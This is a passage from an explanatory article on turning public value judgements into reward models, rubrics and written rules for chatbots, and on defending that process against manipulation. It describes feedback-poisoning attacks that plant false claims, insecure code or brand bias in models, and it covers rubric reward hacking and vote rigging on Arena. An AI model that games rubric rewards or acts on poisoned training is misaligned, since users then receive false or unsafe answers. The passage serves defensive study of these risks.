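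A real reward model can learn from the text to distinguish a friend's secret from a spreadsheet, so it would probably need a smaller weight. The practical way to choose the weight is to train several reward models with different values of w, then test each on value labels and general comparisons held out of training.

Developers can also train a separate reward model on the value labels and take a weighted average of the two models' scores. Suppose the general model scores B 0.5 higher than A, and the value model scores A 0.20 higher than B. A then wins only if the value model gets more than 0.5 / 0.7 = 71% of the weight. If random clicking has shrunk the value model's gap to 0.12, as in the earlier example, the threshold rises to 81%. Label noise therefore has a similar effect to giving the value labels less weight, and a developer could easily mistake the noise for a lower weight. Keeping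 the models separate at least lets a developer change the balance without retraining either one.

The best public evidence on how value labels affect an existing reward model comes from *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), an error analysis presented at the AAAI conference. *SEAL* compares two reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained on three general datasets, covering question answering, summarising and instruction following. The other was trained on the same three plus the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF. The paper reports how often each model gave the higher score to the reply that the HH-RLHF reviewers had preferred.

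| Before the value labels | After the value labels | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with reviewers | Agreed | 48% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% |

Agreement with the reviewers rose from 57% to 74%. The tuned model still disagreed with them on 26% of pairs, even though it had trained on those pairs. The value labels overturned roughly one correct verdict for every three wrong ones they fixed.

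The reward model may not be responsible for all of the 26%, since Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with the dataset's reviewers. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo decide independently which reply in each pair was more helpful or harmless. Its choices matched the reviewers' on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. The labels in that second group may be bad, or the language models may share a bias from the internet text they all learned from. Revel and colleagues couldn't test for a shared bias without access to that text. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference between the replies in 73% of pairs, and when the researchers read examples, they often couldn't tell the two apart either.

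On a contested scenario, a reward model will unavoidably contradict some reviewers. If 55 of 100 reviewers prefer response A and the model scores A higher, it contradicts 45 labels even though it is doing what the developer wanted. Developers should therefore compare how often the model contradicts reviewers' labels with how often reviewers disagree with one another.

*Feature imprint*, a measure from Revel and colleagues, is more useful for everyday work. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark 19 features in every reply, such as harmlessness or eloquence, and used regression to estimate how many points each feature adds to the score with the others held constant. Before training on the value labels, the reward model took off 0.85 points for harmlessness. Afterwards it added 2.09, and its bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So the labels had the intended effect on average, even though a quarter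 of the individual verdicts were wrong. A developer could use the same regression to find out whether a model had learned from medication labels to reward respect for confidences or just a gentle tone. In *SEAL*, when a language model reworded a random 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, agreement with reviewers fell by three percentage points, and only changes in how positive a reply sounded had a statistically significant effect.

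However, HH-RLHF is a large dataset. The analysis does not cover mixing a few thousand community labels into a general dataset many times larger, where the more likely failure is that they have little effect.

### Early systems trained on moral judgements

Researchers tried to train AI systems on community moral judgements before chatbots became common. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which has more than 130,000 examples. Some are long stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the storyteller was in the wrong. The researchers kept only stories with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. This gave them clean labels but excluded stories that divided readers, such as those with a 55/45 split.

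In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues used a model trained on ETHICS to restrain software agents playing 25 text adventure games. When the model rated an action as clearly immoral, the program subtracted a fixed penalty from the agent's estimate of the action's value. This resembles reward shaping, which subtracts the penalty from the reward itself. According to the researchers' annotations of the games, the agents behaved less immorally than agents without the penalty, and they progressed about as far.

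Jiang, Hwang and colleagues aimed for much wider coverage in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Their model, Delphi, learned from 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations and gave acceptable verdicts on about 92% of test cases. Visitors to its public website soon found they could turn a condemnation into approval by adding that the act would make everybody happy. Delphi had learned verdicts without criteria, so nobody could fix this by correcting a criterion.

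### Turning reasons into a rubric

A rubric keeps the criteria behind the judgements. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) built rubrics from the feedback that OpenAI collected for its 2025 public-input study. Each prompt had six ready-made criteria as well as those that participants wrote, and a negative rating on a criterion meant that a reply should avoid what it described. Language models then removed criteria that no one could apply, such as "+1" or a demand to be neutral and also take a side. That left 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt.

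The researchers released two versions. CoVal-full has every usable criterion with its ratings, contradictions included. CoVal-core has at most four criteria per prompt.

To score a reply against the full version, they add up the points for every criterion it meets, then divide by the highest total that any reply could reach. Each criterion is worth

points = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

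The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight grows slowly: 16 raters double it and 81 triple it. One person's own criterion at +10 is worth 10 × 1 = 10 points. A criterion that 16 people rated at +5 on average is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points, exactly the same. Other formulas would treat the two very differently:

| Formula | One person at +10 | 16 people averaging +5 |
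|---|---|---|
| Mean rating only | 10 | 5 |
| Mean × fourth root of raters | 10 | 10 |
| Mean × square root of raters | 10 | 20 |
| Sum of all ratings | 10 | 80 |

This choice matters a lot because participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so each of those criteria has only its author's rating. If all six ready-made criteria remained after cleaning, about nine of the 15 criteria on a typical prompt were each rated by only one person.

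Suppose 16 people rate the criterion "suggests talking to the friend first". Nine give it +8 and seven give it −4, so the mean is 2.75 and the criterion is worth 5.5 points. One participant adds "warns that stopping some medicines suddenly is dangerous" and gives it +10, so it is worth 10 points. The warning is sensible, but it counts for nearly twice as much as the criterion that divided the group. Opposite ratings cancel in the mean, so the more evenly people split on a criterion, the less it affects the score, however strongly they feel.

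Duplicate criteria also distort the total. If three people separately write the warning in different words and each rates it +10, the warning is worth 30 points. As one criterion with three raters, it would be worth about 13.

To produce CoVal-core, a language model with human review rewrites every criterion so that meeting it is desirable, combines those that repeat the same idea, and keeps up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. About 95% of prompts end up with four. A reply's score is the fraction of these criteria it meets.

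Pruning removes repetition, but it also removes disagreement. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full rubric, one criterion limits the reply to economics without moral or religious commentary, another calls for the relevant Islamic context, and a third calls for an assessment of how the practice affects gender equality. The core version drops the first two and keeps a criterion on gender equality. Someone who read only the core version wouldn't know that some people wanted just the economics. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

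In the medication scenario, if "talk to the friend first" rates highly enough to make the top four, "tell the family now" is dropped because the two conflict, and the rubric presents a 55/45 split as unanimous. But "talk to the friend first" has a mean of only 2.75, so it would probably lose its place to safer criteria such as listing warning signs and avoiding blame. The rubric would then reward a careful tone, and the choice between A and B would depend on whatever else is in the reward. A developer who needs to know about the dispute has to go back to the full version. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) did something similar on a very small scale, taking 15 CoVal requests on which people disagreed strongly and having five computer science students rank the answers while thinking aloud.

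### How well the rubrics predict preferences

Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. For each prompt, participants ranked the original crowd favourite, a rewrite of it that added points from the rubric, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

When two replies had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, because averaging many people's rankings removes some of their individual quirks. CoVal-full put pairs of replies in the same order as the crowd 75% of the time, and CoVal-core did so 76% of the time. CoVal-full and CoVal-core agreed with each other on the order about 90% of the time, which suggests that four criteria do almost as well as fifteen.

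But all three replies were derived from the same crowd favourite, which in the medication scenario would mean ranking three versions of answer A. The test shows that the rubrics can separate better versions of an answer from worse ones, but it gives much less evidence about whether they can rank answers that reflect rival values. The original study's four replies did represent different opinions, and the scores matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs for the full version and 58% for the core. That test also favoured the rubrics more, because the same participants had written criteria after reading those replies. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two sets of figures directly because the replies differed so much, but the lower figures are the better guide for a developer with a contested scenario.

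Participants more reliably preferred the higher-scoring reply when the difference between the two scores was large. When it was small, they were nearly evenly divided, so a developer could act only on large differences.

The criteria also make a score easy to question. On one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5's thinking version scored higher than its chat version because it expressed unconditional love and supplied a short script. Anyone who thinks expressing unconditional love shouldn't count can delete that criterion and see whether the order changes.

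### Using a rubric as the reward

OpenAI's researchers offer CoVal mainly as a diagnostic tool. They warn that a model trained to maximise the score could produce long checklist replies that meet each criterion superficially. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening with medical and science rubrics, though those rubrics didn't come from a community.

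Mahmoud and colleagues trained one set of models with a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then had three leading models check whether the trained models deserved credit on criteria where they had just begun to earn it. With the cheap grader on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

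Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the cases where they wrongly gave credit, the criterion asked for several things and the reply contained only some of them, so a criterion like "Lists warning signs and says whom to call" should be split into two. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the reply only implied, such as an unstated reason for talking to the friend first. In the remaining 29%, the reply was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

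Even with a better grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the models trained with it, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the model as it was before training. The replies had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, and most of the gains came from criteria that reward including something, so longer replies had more chances to score. If community reviewers mostly ask for things to be included, the developer has to add criteria that penalize padding and false claims.

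### Writing a rule from public votes

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals using Polis, an online tool for large group discussions. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

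Moderators cut these to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but also proposals that a constitution couldn't deliver, such as having the AI report illegal activity. Polis then sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the product of its support in each group:

group-aware consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2).

The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other think a chatbot should protect a friend's confidence, the statement scores 0.09 and fails. Like other forms of bridging, this method produces a constitution that most people can accept but that does not address the medication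 dispute.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal reasoning, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, because a statement that 60% of all participants support can still fail if one group rejects it. But a minority spread across both groups does not have this protection.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one. The public version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the subject in a positive way, where the standard model would refuse. The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on publicly written principles, but not that the principles caused each change. Huang and colleagues had no direct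 measure of how closely the model followed them. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to design and test such constitutions, noted that nobody had examined how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle. It also cites earlier work in which a few general principles made an assistant fairly harmless, but specific ones gave better control over details. Votes across opposing groups favour general principles.

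### Inferring rules from ranked answers

OpenAI's 2025 process worked in the opposite direction, using participants' rankings of replies to change the Model Spec. To compare the rankings with the existing rules, the company built a *Model Spec Ranker*, a reasoning model (GPT-5 Thinking) that read the Spec and ranked the same four replies as the participants did.

People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure depends on how the ranker interprets a document that leaves many cases open. The ranker's underlying model had also learned from human preferences, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement reflects support for the rules and how much reflects a shared taste in replies.

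OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements between participants and the ranker into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with participants. In one variant the model read large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, and in another it read one conversation at a time to catch subtler points. The two variants' proposals largely overlapped. In the human-first version, a researcher read the feedback and drafted changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

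The automated method can handle far more feedback, but it missed some things the researcher caught. In one conversation, only the researcher inferred that participants wanted the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The medication scenario shows how this can happen. A ranker that already puts A above B agrees with 55% of reviewers, and reversing the order would lower that to 45%. Adding an exception for emergencies wouldn't change agreement, because the reviewed case isn't an emergency, so a method that keeps only changes that raise agreement would discard it. A person who read the answers to "Which fact, if different, would change your first choice?" would see that the rule needs the exception.

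OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. They separated clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle, and were less willing to change the rules with the most authority. The available accounts of the wording are summaries by AI vendors, which are weaker sources than OpenAI's own text. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one adopted change clarified that the rule allowing political content for a broad audience applies regardless of topic, party or politician. Many participants also wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular people or groups. OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it already intended to allow this, but postponed the change until it had better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI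 Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same two decisions and reasons.

### Who should have the last word?

The developer has good reason to review proposals, because participants judged each conversation without considering wider social effects. OpenAI also had to ask whether its models could reliably work out a user's intent, which rankings of replies could not show. Someone has to check that a new rule fits the others, too. In OpenAI's experience, no individual can keep in mind all the behaviours, training methods and consequences, but staff from different departments can often reach real agreement once they write down the trade-offs precisely.

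The objection is that the company then decides everything that matters. OpenAI chose the prompts, built the ranker, drafted the proposals and approved the text. The change it adopted clarified an existing rule, but it overruled what many participants wanted on tailored political content. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers community governance of AI, concludes that the major developers have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. It also mentions that earlier experiments funded by OpenAI ran into practical obstacles, including frequent shifts in public opinion and difficulty combining views on polarising issues.

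In Coyne's terms, OpenAI used participants' judgements as evidence and gave them no authority. That is defensible if the company describes it that way and explains each refusal. The refusal of tailored political content is easy to defend, since that content endangers people outside the conversation. A larger gap is that OpenAI, as it acknowledges, never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. This step is feasible, since in February 2025 OpenAI described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour. A developer could keep its veto and still ask reviewers whether the drafted rule matches what they meant, and publish the answer.

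### Comparing the three targets

| | Reward model | Rubric | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Outsiders with access can measure which features raise the score, but can't look up a reason | Anyone can read the criteria and ratings, though someone must check the grader's verdicts | Anyone can read and dispute the text, but models may interpret it differently |
| Reach beyond reviewed cases | Scores any reply, with little warning when it guesses badly | CoVal's criteria apply to one prompt each | Covers every case its wording fits, including some that no reviewer considered |
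| Ease of reversal | Remove the labels and retrain the reward model | Delete a criterion and rescore at once | Edit the text at once |

The last row compares only the targets. If the trained model has already learned from a bad label, criterion or rule, deleting it doesn't undo that, and the developer has to retrain the model. A rule is still the easiest to correct in public, because users can point to the sentence they object to and see when it changes. OpenAI similarly argues that a published rule lets people tell whether a strange reply is a mistake or intended.

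Reach, meaning which other situations the judgements end up affecting, is the hardest to judge in advance. A reward model trained on the medication scenario will also score replies about a friend who has stopped drinking or started again, and nobody knows how it will score them until they test it. A rule about "a friend's medical secrets" would also cover an affair that exposed someone to infection, which its writers may not have had in mind. CoVal's rubrics avoid this problem because they apply only to their own prompts, but a person or a model then has to write new criteria for every new situation.

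A developer can combine a reward model, a rubric and written rules. For the medication scenario, the emergency exception belongs in a written rule, because reviewers on both sides accept it and a mistake could be fatal. Criteria such as listing warning signs and not guessing at a diagnosis suit a rubric, since a grader can check them in the text. The 55/45 preference for A is the hardest part to encode, because a rule or a pruned rubric would turn it into a fixed answer, and a reward model can do the same once training magnifies the gap. The safest use of such a narrow result is probably a default that suggests talking to the friend first, explains why some people would tell the family, and lets the user decide.

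## Guarding against reviewers who try to steer the result

Unlike careless reviewers, some reviewers want a particular answer to win. A chatbot that advises millions of people is worth influencing, and if its developer accepts labels from the public, submitting them is an easy way to try.

Some reviewers try to steer the result by exaggerating an opinion they really hold. For example, a reviewer who mildly prefers answer B ("tell the family now") may give answer A the lowest possible rating to help B win. Such a reviewer controls only their own labels.

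In an organised campaign, real people agree to take part together. For example, the members of a support group for patients' relatives might all choose B. All their labels may be honest, but the group is overrepresented among the reviewers. The distortion therefore resembles a biased sample more than a lie, and the developer can't fairly accuse any member of cheating.

Fake accounts let one person vote many times. Whether that person holds a sincere view or works for somebody else, the labels no longer all come from different reviewers.

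*Feedback poisoning* means submitting labels to push the trained model towards a chosen behaviour. Poisoners may use fake accounts, and they often control more than the labels. A chatbot user also writes the prompts, and a contributor to a public dataset can write both the prompts and the responses. Their aim may be unrelated to the question under review. For example, a drug company could use the medication scenario to get its product mentioned, whichever answer wins.

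### How few votes it takes

Let m be the share of all labels that are fixed votes for B, cast regardless of the details of the scenario. The honest reviewers still split 55/45, so

A's recorded share = 0.55 × (1 − m).

This falls to one half when m = 1 − 0.5/0.55 = 1/11, or 9.1%. One fixed vote in every eleven labels erases A's lead, and any more puts B ahead. If the honest share for A is p, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2p), which gives 17% for a 60/40 split and 44% for 90/10, so narrow results are the easiest to overturn. An attacker who can change existing labels needs even fewer votes, because switching five of A's 55 votes to B creates a tie.

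When few people review a scenario, a handful of them can change the result. Fifteen honest reviewers would typically split eight to seven in favour of A, and two more who always vote for B would make it nine to eight for B. Chance also affects the result in such a small group. Honest reviewers alone would put B ahead in about 35% of groups of 15, and the two extra votes raise this to 55%.

Random clicking does much less damage, because half the random labels go to each side. The table compares the two by estimating how often the trained model would give answer A, using the first section's idealised calculation with β at 0.1.

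| Share of labels affected | Random clicks: A's recorded share | Random clicks: model gives A | Fixed votes for B: A's recorded share | Fixed votes for B: model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 88% | 55% | 88% |
| 5% | 54.8% | 87% | 52.3% | 71% |
| 10% | 54.5% | 86% | 49.5% | 45% |
| 20% | 54% | 83% | 44% | 8% |

Fixed votes can reverse A's lead, which random clicks can't. They also change the model's behaviour well before they reach the 9.1% threshold, because training magnifies the gap between the scores. If the developer takes a majority vote before training, fixed votes have no effect below 9.1% and reverse the result above it. More data helps only if honest labels grow faster than the attacker's.

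### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

A fixed vote can be honest, but averaging ratings also gives people a reason to misreport them, as the earlier example of three ratings showed. In the medication scenario, two people can be enough to change the result. Suppose A's 55 supporters rate A 70 and B 60, while B's 45 supporters rate A 60 and B 70. A leads by one point on average, but if two of B's supporters enter 100 for B and 1 for A, B leads by 0.78 points.

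Asking reviewers to choose between two answers removes this opportunity, because nobody can choose B more than once. With three answers, it returns in another form. In the earlier Borda count example, B beat A because every reviewer ranked B above C, the reply that tells the user to phone the family behind the friend's back. If 36 of A's 55 supporters falsely rank C above B, B's average falls from 1.45 points to 1.09, and A wins with 1.10. Voting theorists call this tactic burying. It also raises C's average from 0.45 to 0.81, so the reward model learns that C is nearly as good as B, even though every reviewer considers it worse.

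*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that reviewers become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, so developers should choose the rule with reviewers' incentives in mind. Hiding the rule would make lying harder, but it would stop outsiders from checking how the developer counted the votes.

### Can any rule make honesty the best policy?

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Majority vote between two answers is strategyproof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, covers votes with three or more possible winners and no limits on how people may rank them. In such votes, the only strategyproof rule that picks a winner without using chance is dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins. The theorem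 doesn't establish that misreporting often helps. Burying B, for example, requires 36 people and a good guess at how everyone else will vote.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to reward learning. It uses a small example to show that a reviewer can gain by lying under an existing method for combining diverse reviewers' preferences. Adapted to the medication scenario, the example has one reviewer who cares only about privacy and another who cares only about safety. A compromise reply is worth 0.5 on each quality, and a second reply is worth 0.75 on privacy and nothing on safety. The compromise wins by 1.0 to 0.75 in total satisfaction. But if the privacy reviewer labels as though safety were a fault, the two opinions on safety cancel, and the method scores the compromise at 0.5 and the private reply at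 0.75. The private reply then wins, which raises the lying reviewer's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other's to zero.

In the worst case, a single strategic reviewer can destroy nearly all the satisfaction this method could have achieved. Preventing lies completely also limits the satisfaction a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k reviewers, a fully strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction, which is 1% for a hundred reviewers. This is because such a method must either follow one reviewer or choose between two fixed options, and there are always cases where this suits almost nobody. Those cases are extreme, since they require nearly everyone to want the opposite of what that one reviewer wants, or both fixed options to be almost worthless.

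They propose a method that gives up a little honesty for much better results:

1. Estimate separately how much each reviewer values each quality of a reply, with a margin of error.
2. For each quality, take the median across reviewers.
3. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

An exaggerated opinion hardly moves a median, but errors in the estimates leave a small incentive to lie. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of labels per reviewer, so four times as many labels halve it. The method's distance from the best result has an upper limit of roughly

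√(d/k) + k × √(d/n).

Adding reviewers reduces the first part but increases the second. With ten times as many reviewers, each must supply a hundred times as many labels to keep the second part from growing. That is hard to achieve when each panel member judges 20 prompts.

The evidence for the method consists of proofs that depend on strong assumptions. Reviewers' preferences must be weighted sums of known qualities, and the developer must be able to adjust the model on each quality independently. In the medication scenario, telling the family may increase safety only by giving up privacy, so the second assumption fails exactly where people disagree.

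*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler group of strategyproof rules, also under the weighted-sum assumption. Under these rules, the developer treats every question as a separate choice between two answers, records which side each reviewer takes, ignores how strongly they feel, and never lets an extra vote for A reduce A's chances. One such rule picks a reviewer at random for each question and follows their choice. A single trained model can imitate this rule. In the medication scenario, it would give A in 55% of conversations and B in 45%.

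A rule that ignores strength of feeling can let a majority with mild preferences outvote a few people with a great deal at stake, as in the earlier Pell Grant example, and in theory the loss has no limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated this loss using real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot replies. The loss was limited in all four cases because this pattern of preferences didn't arise. On the chatbot replies, however, the rule left some of the 2,387 reviewers worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random.

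They also show that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule when reviewers always pick the answer they prefer and the training questions match those the model will face. This is compatible with the burying example because it depends on the model choosing between any two answers roughly in proportion to their support. A's supporters then get a worse result from lying whenever the model has to choose between B and C. That disadvantage disappears if training pushes the model towards the single top-scoring answer.

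None of these rules protects against vote rigging. Someone who prefers B can vote for it honestly from ten accounts, and a strategyproof rule will count all ten votes.

### What attackers achieved in the laboratory

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with the access of an ordinary chatbot user, who could write prompts and click thumbs up or down but could not write the model's replies. The attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes produced a false claim, then gave the claim a thumbs up when it appeared. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback from a public dataset and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the combined data.

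When 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker, the model picked the attacker's account of an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate was 73% with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% without poisoning. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer who watched only that score would not have noticed the attack.

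Multiple-choice tests make the attack look stronger than it is, because they show the model the false answer. When the researchers asked open questions, the invented animal and the false news hardly appeared at these levels of poisoning. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of the replies contained the attacker's content. But with 10% of the data poisoned, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it something new. Answer B is more like the insecure code than the invented animal, because any chatbot can already advise telling the family.

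The main experiments used a training method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of responses, the reported effect was only about 11% on multiple choice and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable, but based on these figures, the training method appears to matter a lot.

They also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. They attribute this to poisoned examples all pushing the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them. The 9.1% threshold therefore applies to labels on the same or similar questions, and if nobody else has labelled a subject, nothing counteracts the attacker's labels. Two fixed votes are negligible among the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment, but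 they can still decide the result for a scenario that only 17 people judged.

Earlier experiments gave the attacker much more control. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who adds complete comparisons, including the responses, to a public dataset to make a model praise or criticise a chosen target, such as Coca Cola or Planned Parenthood. The researchers added 3,500 comparisons to a set of 349,000 taken from Reddit (1%) and 2,000 to the 44,000 in part of HH-RLHF (about 5%).

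The resulting reward models scored the attacker's text above the reply that people had originally preferred in 80 to 95% of cases. On HH-RLHF, a clean reward model did so in 14 to 31% of cases. In most experiments, one round of training on the poisoned reward at least doubled how often the language model produced the text the attacker wanted. Yet the reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, so the usual test did not reveal the poisoning. The models were older and smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Hillel and colleagues place *PoisonBench*, another test from 2024, in the same category because its attacker also controls both the prompt and the response.

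### Rigged votes on public rankings

Arena, the public site where visitors compare models, ranks them with the same Bradley-Terry calculation that a reward model uses. Two studies from January 2025 tested how easily someone could rig the ranking. Both added simulated votes to records of real ones instead of casting false votes on the live site.

Arena hides the names of the two models until the user has voted. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple text analysis could identify a particular model's replies with more than 95% accuracy. An attacker could therefore wait for that model to appear and vote for it. In the paper's simulation, moving a model from second place to first took about 700 votes, and moving one from fifth to first took about 3,100. Because Arena picks the models at random, those 3,100 votes required around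 206,000 visits to the voting page.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can avoid much of the wait for the target model to appear. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can help the target by lowering a rival's score. In simulations, an attacker who voted in every comparison could raise a model's rank with hundreds of votes. With 20,000 votes, the target rose about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included the target. Adding 100,000 votes from honest users reduced the gain by about one place on average.

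The same connection exists inside a reward model, so someone who never sees the medication scenario can influence how the model scores it by labeling similar situations. How far this works in practice is unknown, because a reward model's scores depend on shared parameters rather than a simple table of wins. Arena's operators told the researchers that, as of January 2025, they knew of no attempts to rig the ranking. That is mildly reassuring, though a careful attempt would be hard to detect.

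### Small numbers in Community Notes

People have an obvious reason to manipulate Community Notes, since a note can change how the public reads a politician's post. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 a note needed only about five ratings to earn unhelpful status, compared with ten for helpful status. Meeting these minimums doesn't guarantee either status, but they are low enough that a small group could affect the result. A group trying to get a note rated unhelpful may also need fewer people than one trying to get it rated helpful.

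The Community Writer automatically deletes notes with poor early ratings, which adds to the risk. It checks for new ratings every minute, so a few hostile early raters could, in principle, get a note removed before most people have judged it. The software counts ratings separately for each range of viewpoints, which should make a rush of ratings from one side less effective. Miller and colleagues don't measure coordinated rating, so their work doesn't show whether anyone has exploited this weakness.

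Bridging stops a camp from winning by numbers alone, but attackers can still infiltrate a camp, and the smaller camp takes fewer accounts to sway. In the earlier example with 80 privacy-minded volunteers and 20 safety-minded ones, 16 accounts that passed as members of the safety camp and rated A helpful would raise A's score from 0.1 to 0.3, level with the compromise reply. Doing the same for B would take 64 accounts in the privacy camp. Because the system infers viewpoints from past ratings, each account would first have to build a convincing record, which takes time but not much skill.

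### Identity checks, limits and random assignment

The most direct defence against fake accounts is to make them hard to create and use. X requires anyone who runs an AI note writer to have a verified email address and phone number. It also limits how many notes the writer can submit based on how its earlier notes were rated, allowing 50 a day if the net share rated helpful is 10% and 500 a day if it is 20%. Arena already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote, and was adding logins when the 2025 study appeared.

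Identity checks don't stop an organized campaign by real people, and they discourage some of the reviewers a developer most needs. Someone who has stopped taking psychiatric medication may not want a company to store that fact with their phone number. An outside polling firm could check identities and pass on only anonymous labels, though this would cost more.

A limit on each person's votes would hinder the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, who needed at least a hundred examples on one subject. But other safeguards, including repeat questions, reliability estimates and the median method, need many labels from each person. A sensible compromise is to limit each reviewer's influence on any single scenario while letting them judge many scenarios.

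Assigning scenarios at random helps prevent an attacker from concentrating accounts on one of them. If reviewers can choose their own scenarios, an attacker who controls 1% of the accounts can use all of them on the medication question. If the developer assigns 17 reviewers at random, the chance that at least two belong to the attacker is about 1.2%. It rises to 21% when the attacker controls 5% of the accounts. However, random assignment prevents reviewers from choosing subjects they know about, and developers can't use it for thumbs data because chatbot users write their own prompts. The Arena simulations also suggest that an attacker could exploit comparisons between other answers.

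### Delays and separate data

Holding labels back for a few weeks before training gives the developer time to notice a sudden burst of votes from new accounts and remove them. It doesn't help against accounts that behave normally for months, and it delays useful corrections. If reviewers discover that the model gives dangerous advice about stopping insulin, waiting weeks to correct it would be reckless. The developer can handle urgent reports separately, with a person checking each one.

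Baumgärtner and colleagues found the poisoned comparisons difficult to detect because they closely resembled ordinary ones. Training the reward model and the language model on different data kept the attacker's text from entering the process twice. This weakened the attack but didn't eliminate it, and it leaves less data for each stage.

### Paying for honest labels

Payment could give reviewers a reason to be honest when no answer is officially correct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to two older ideas, output agreement and Bayesian truth serum. Output agreement pays people when their answers match, which can reward dishonesty on contested questions. If 55% of reviewers answer A and 45% answer B, a reviewer who prefers B is more likely to match a random colleague, and so be paid, by answering A.

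Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, also asks reviewers to predict how others will answer. It pays a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

bonus = ln(actual share / average predicted share).

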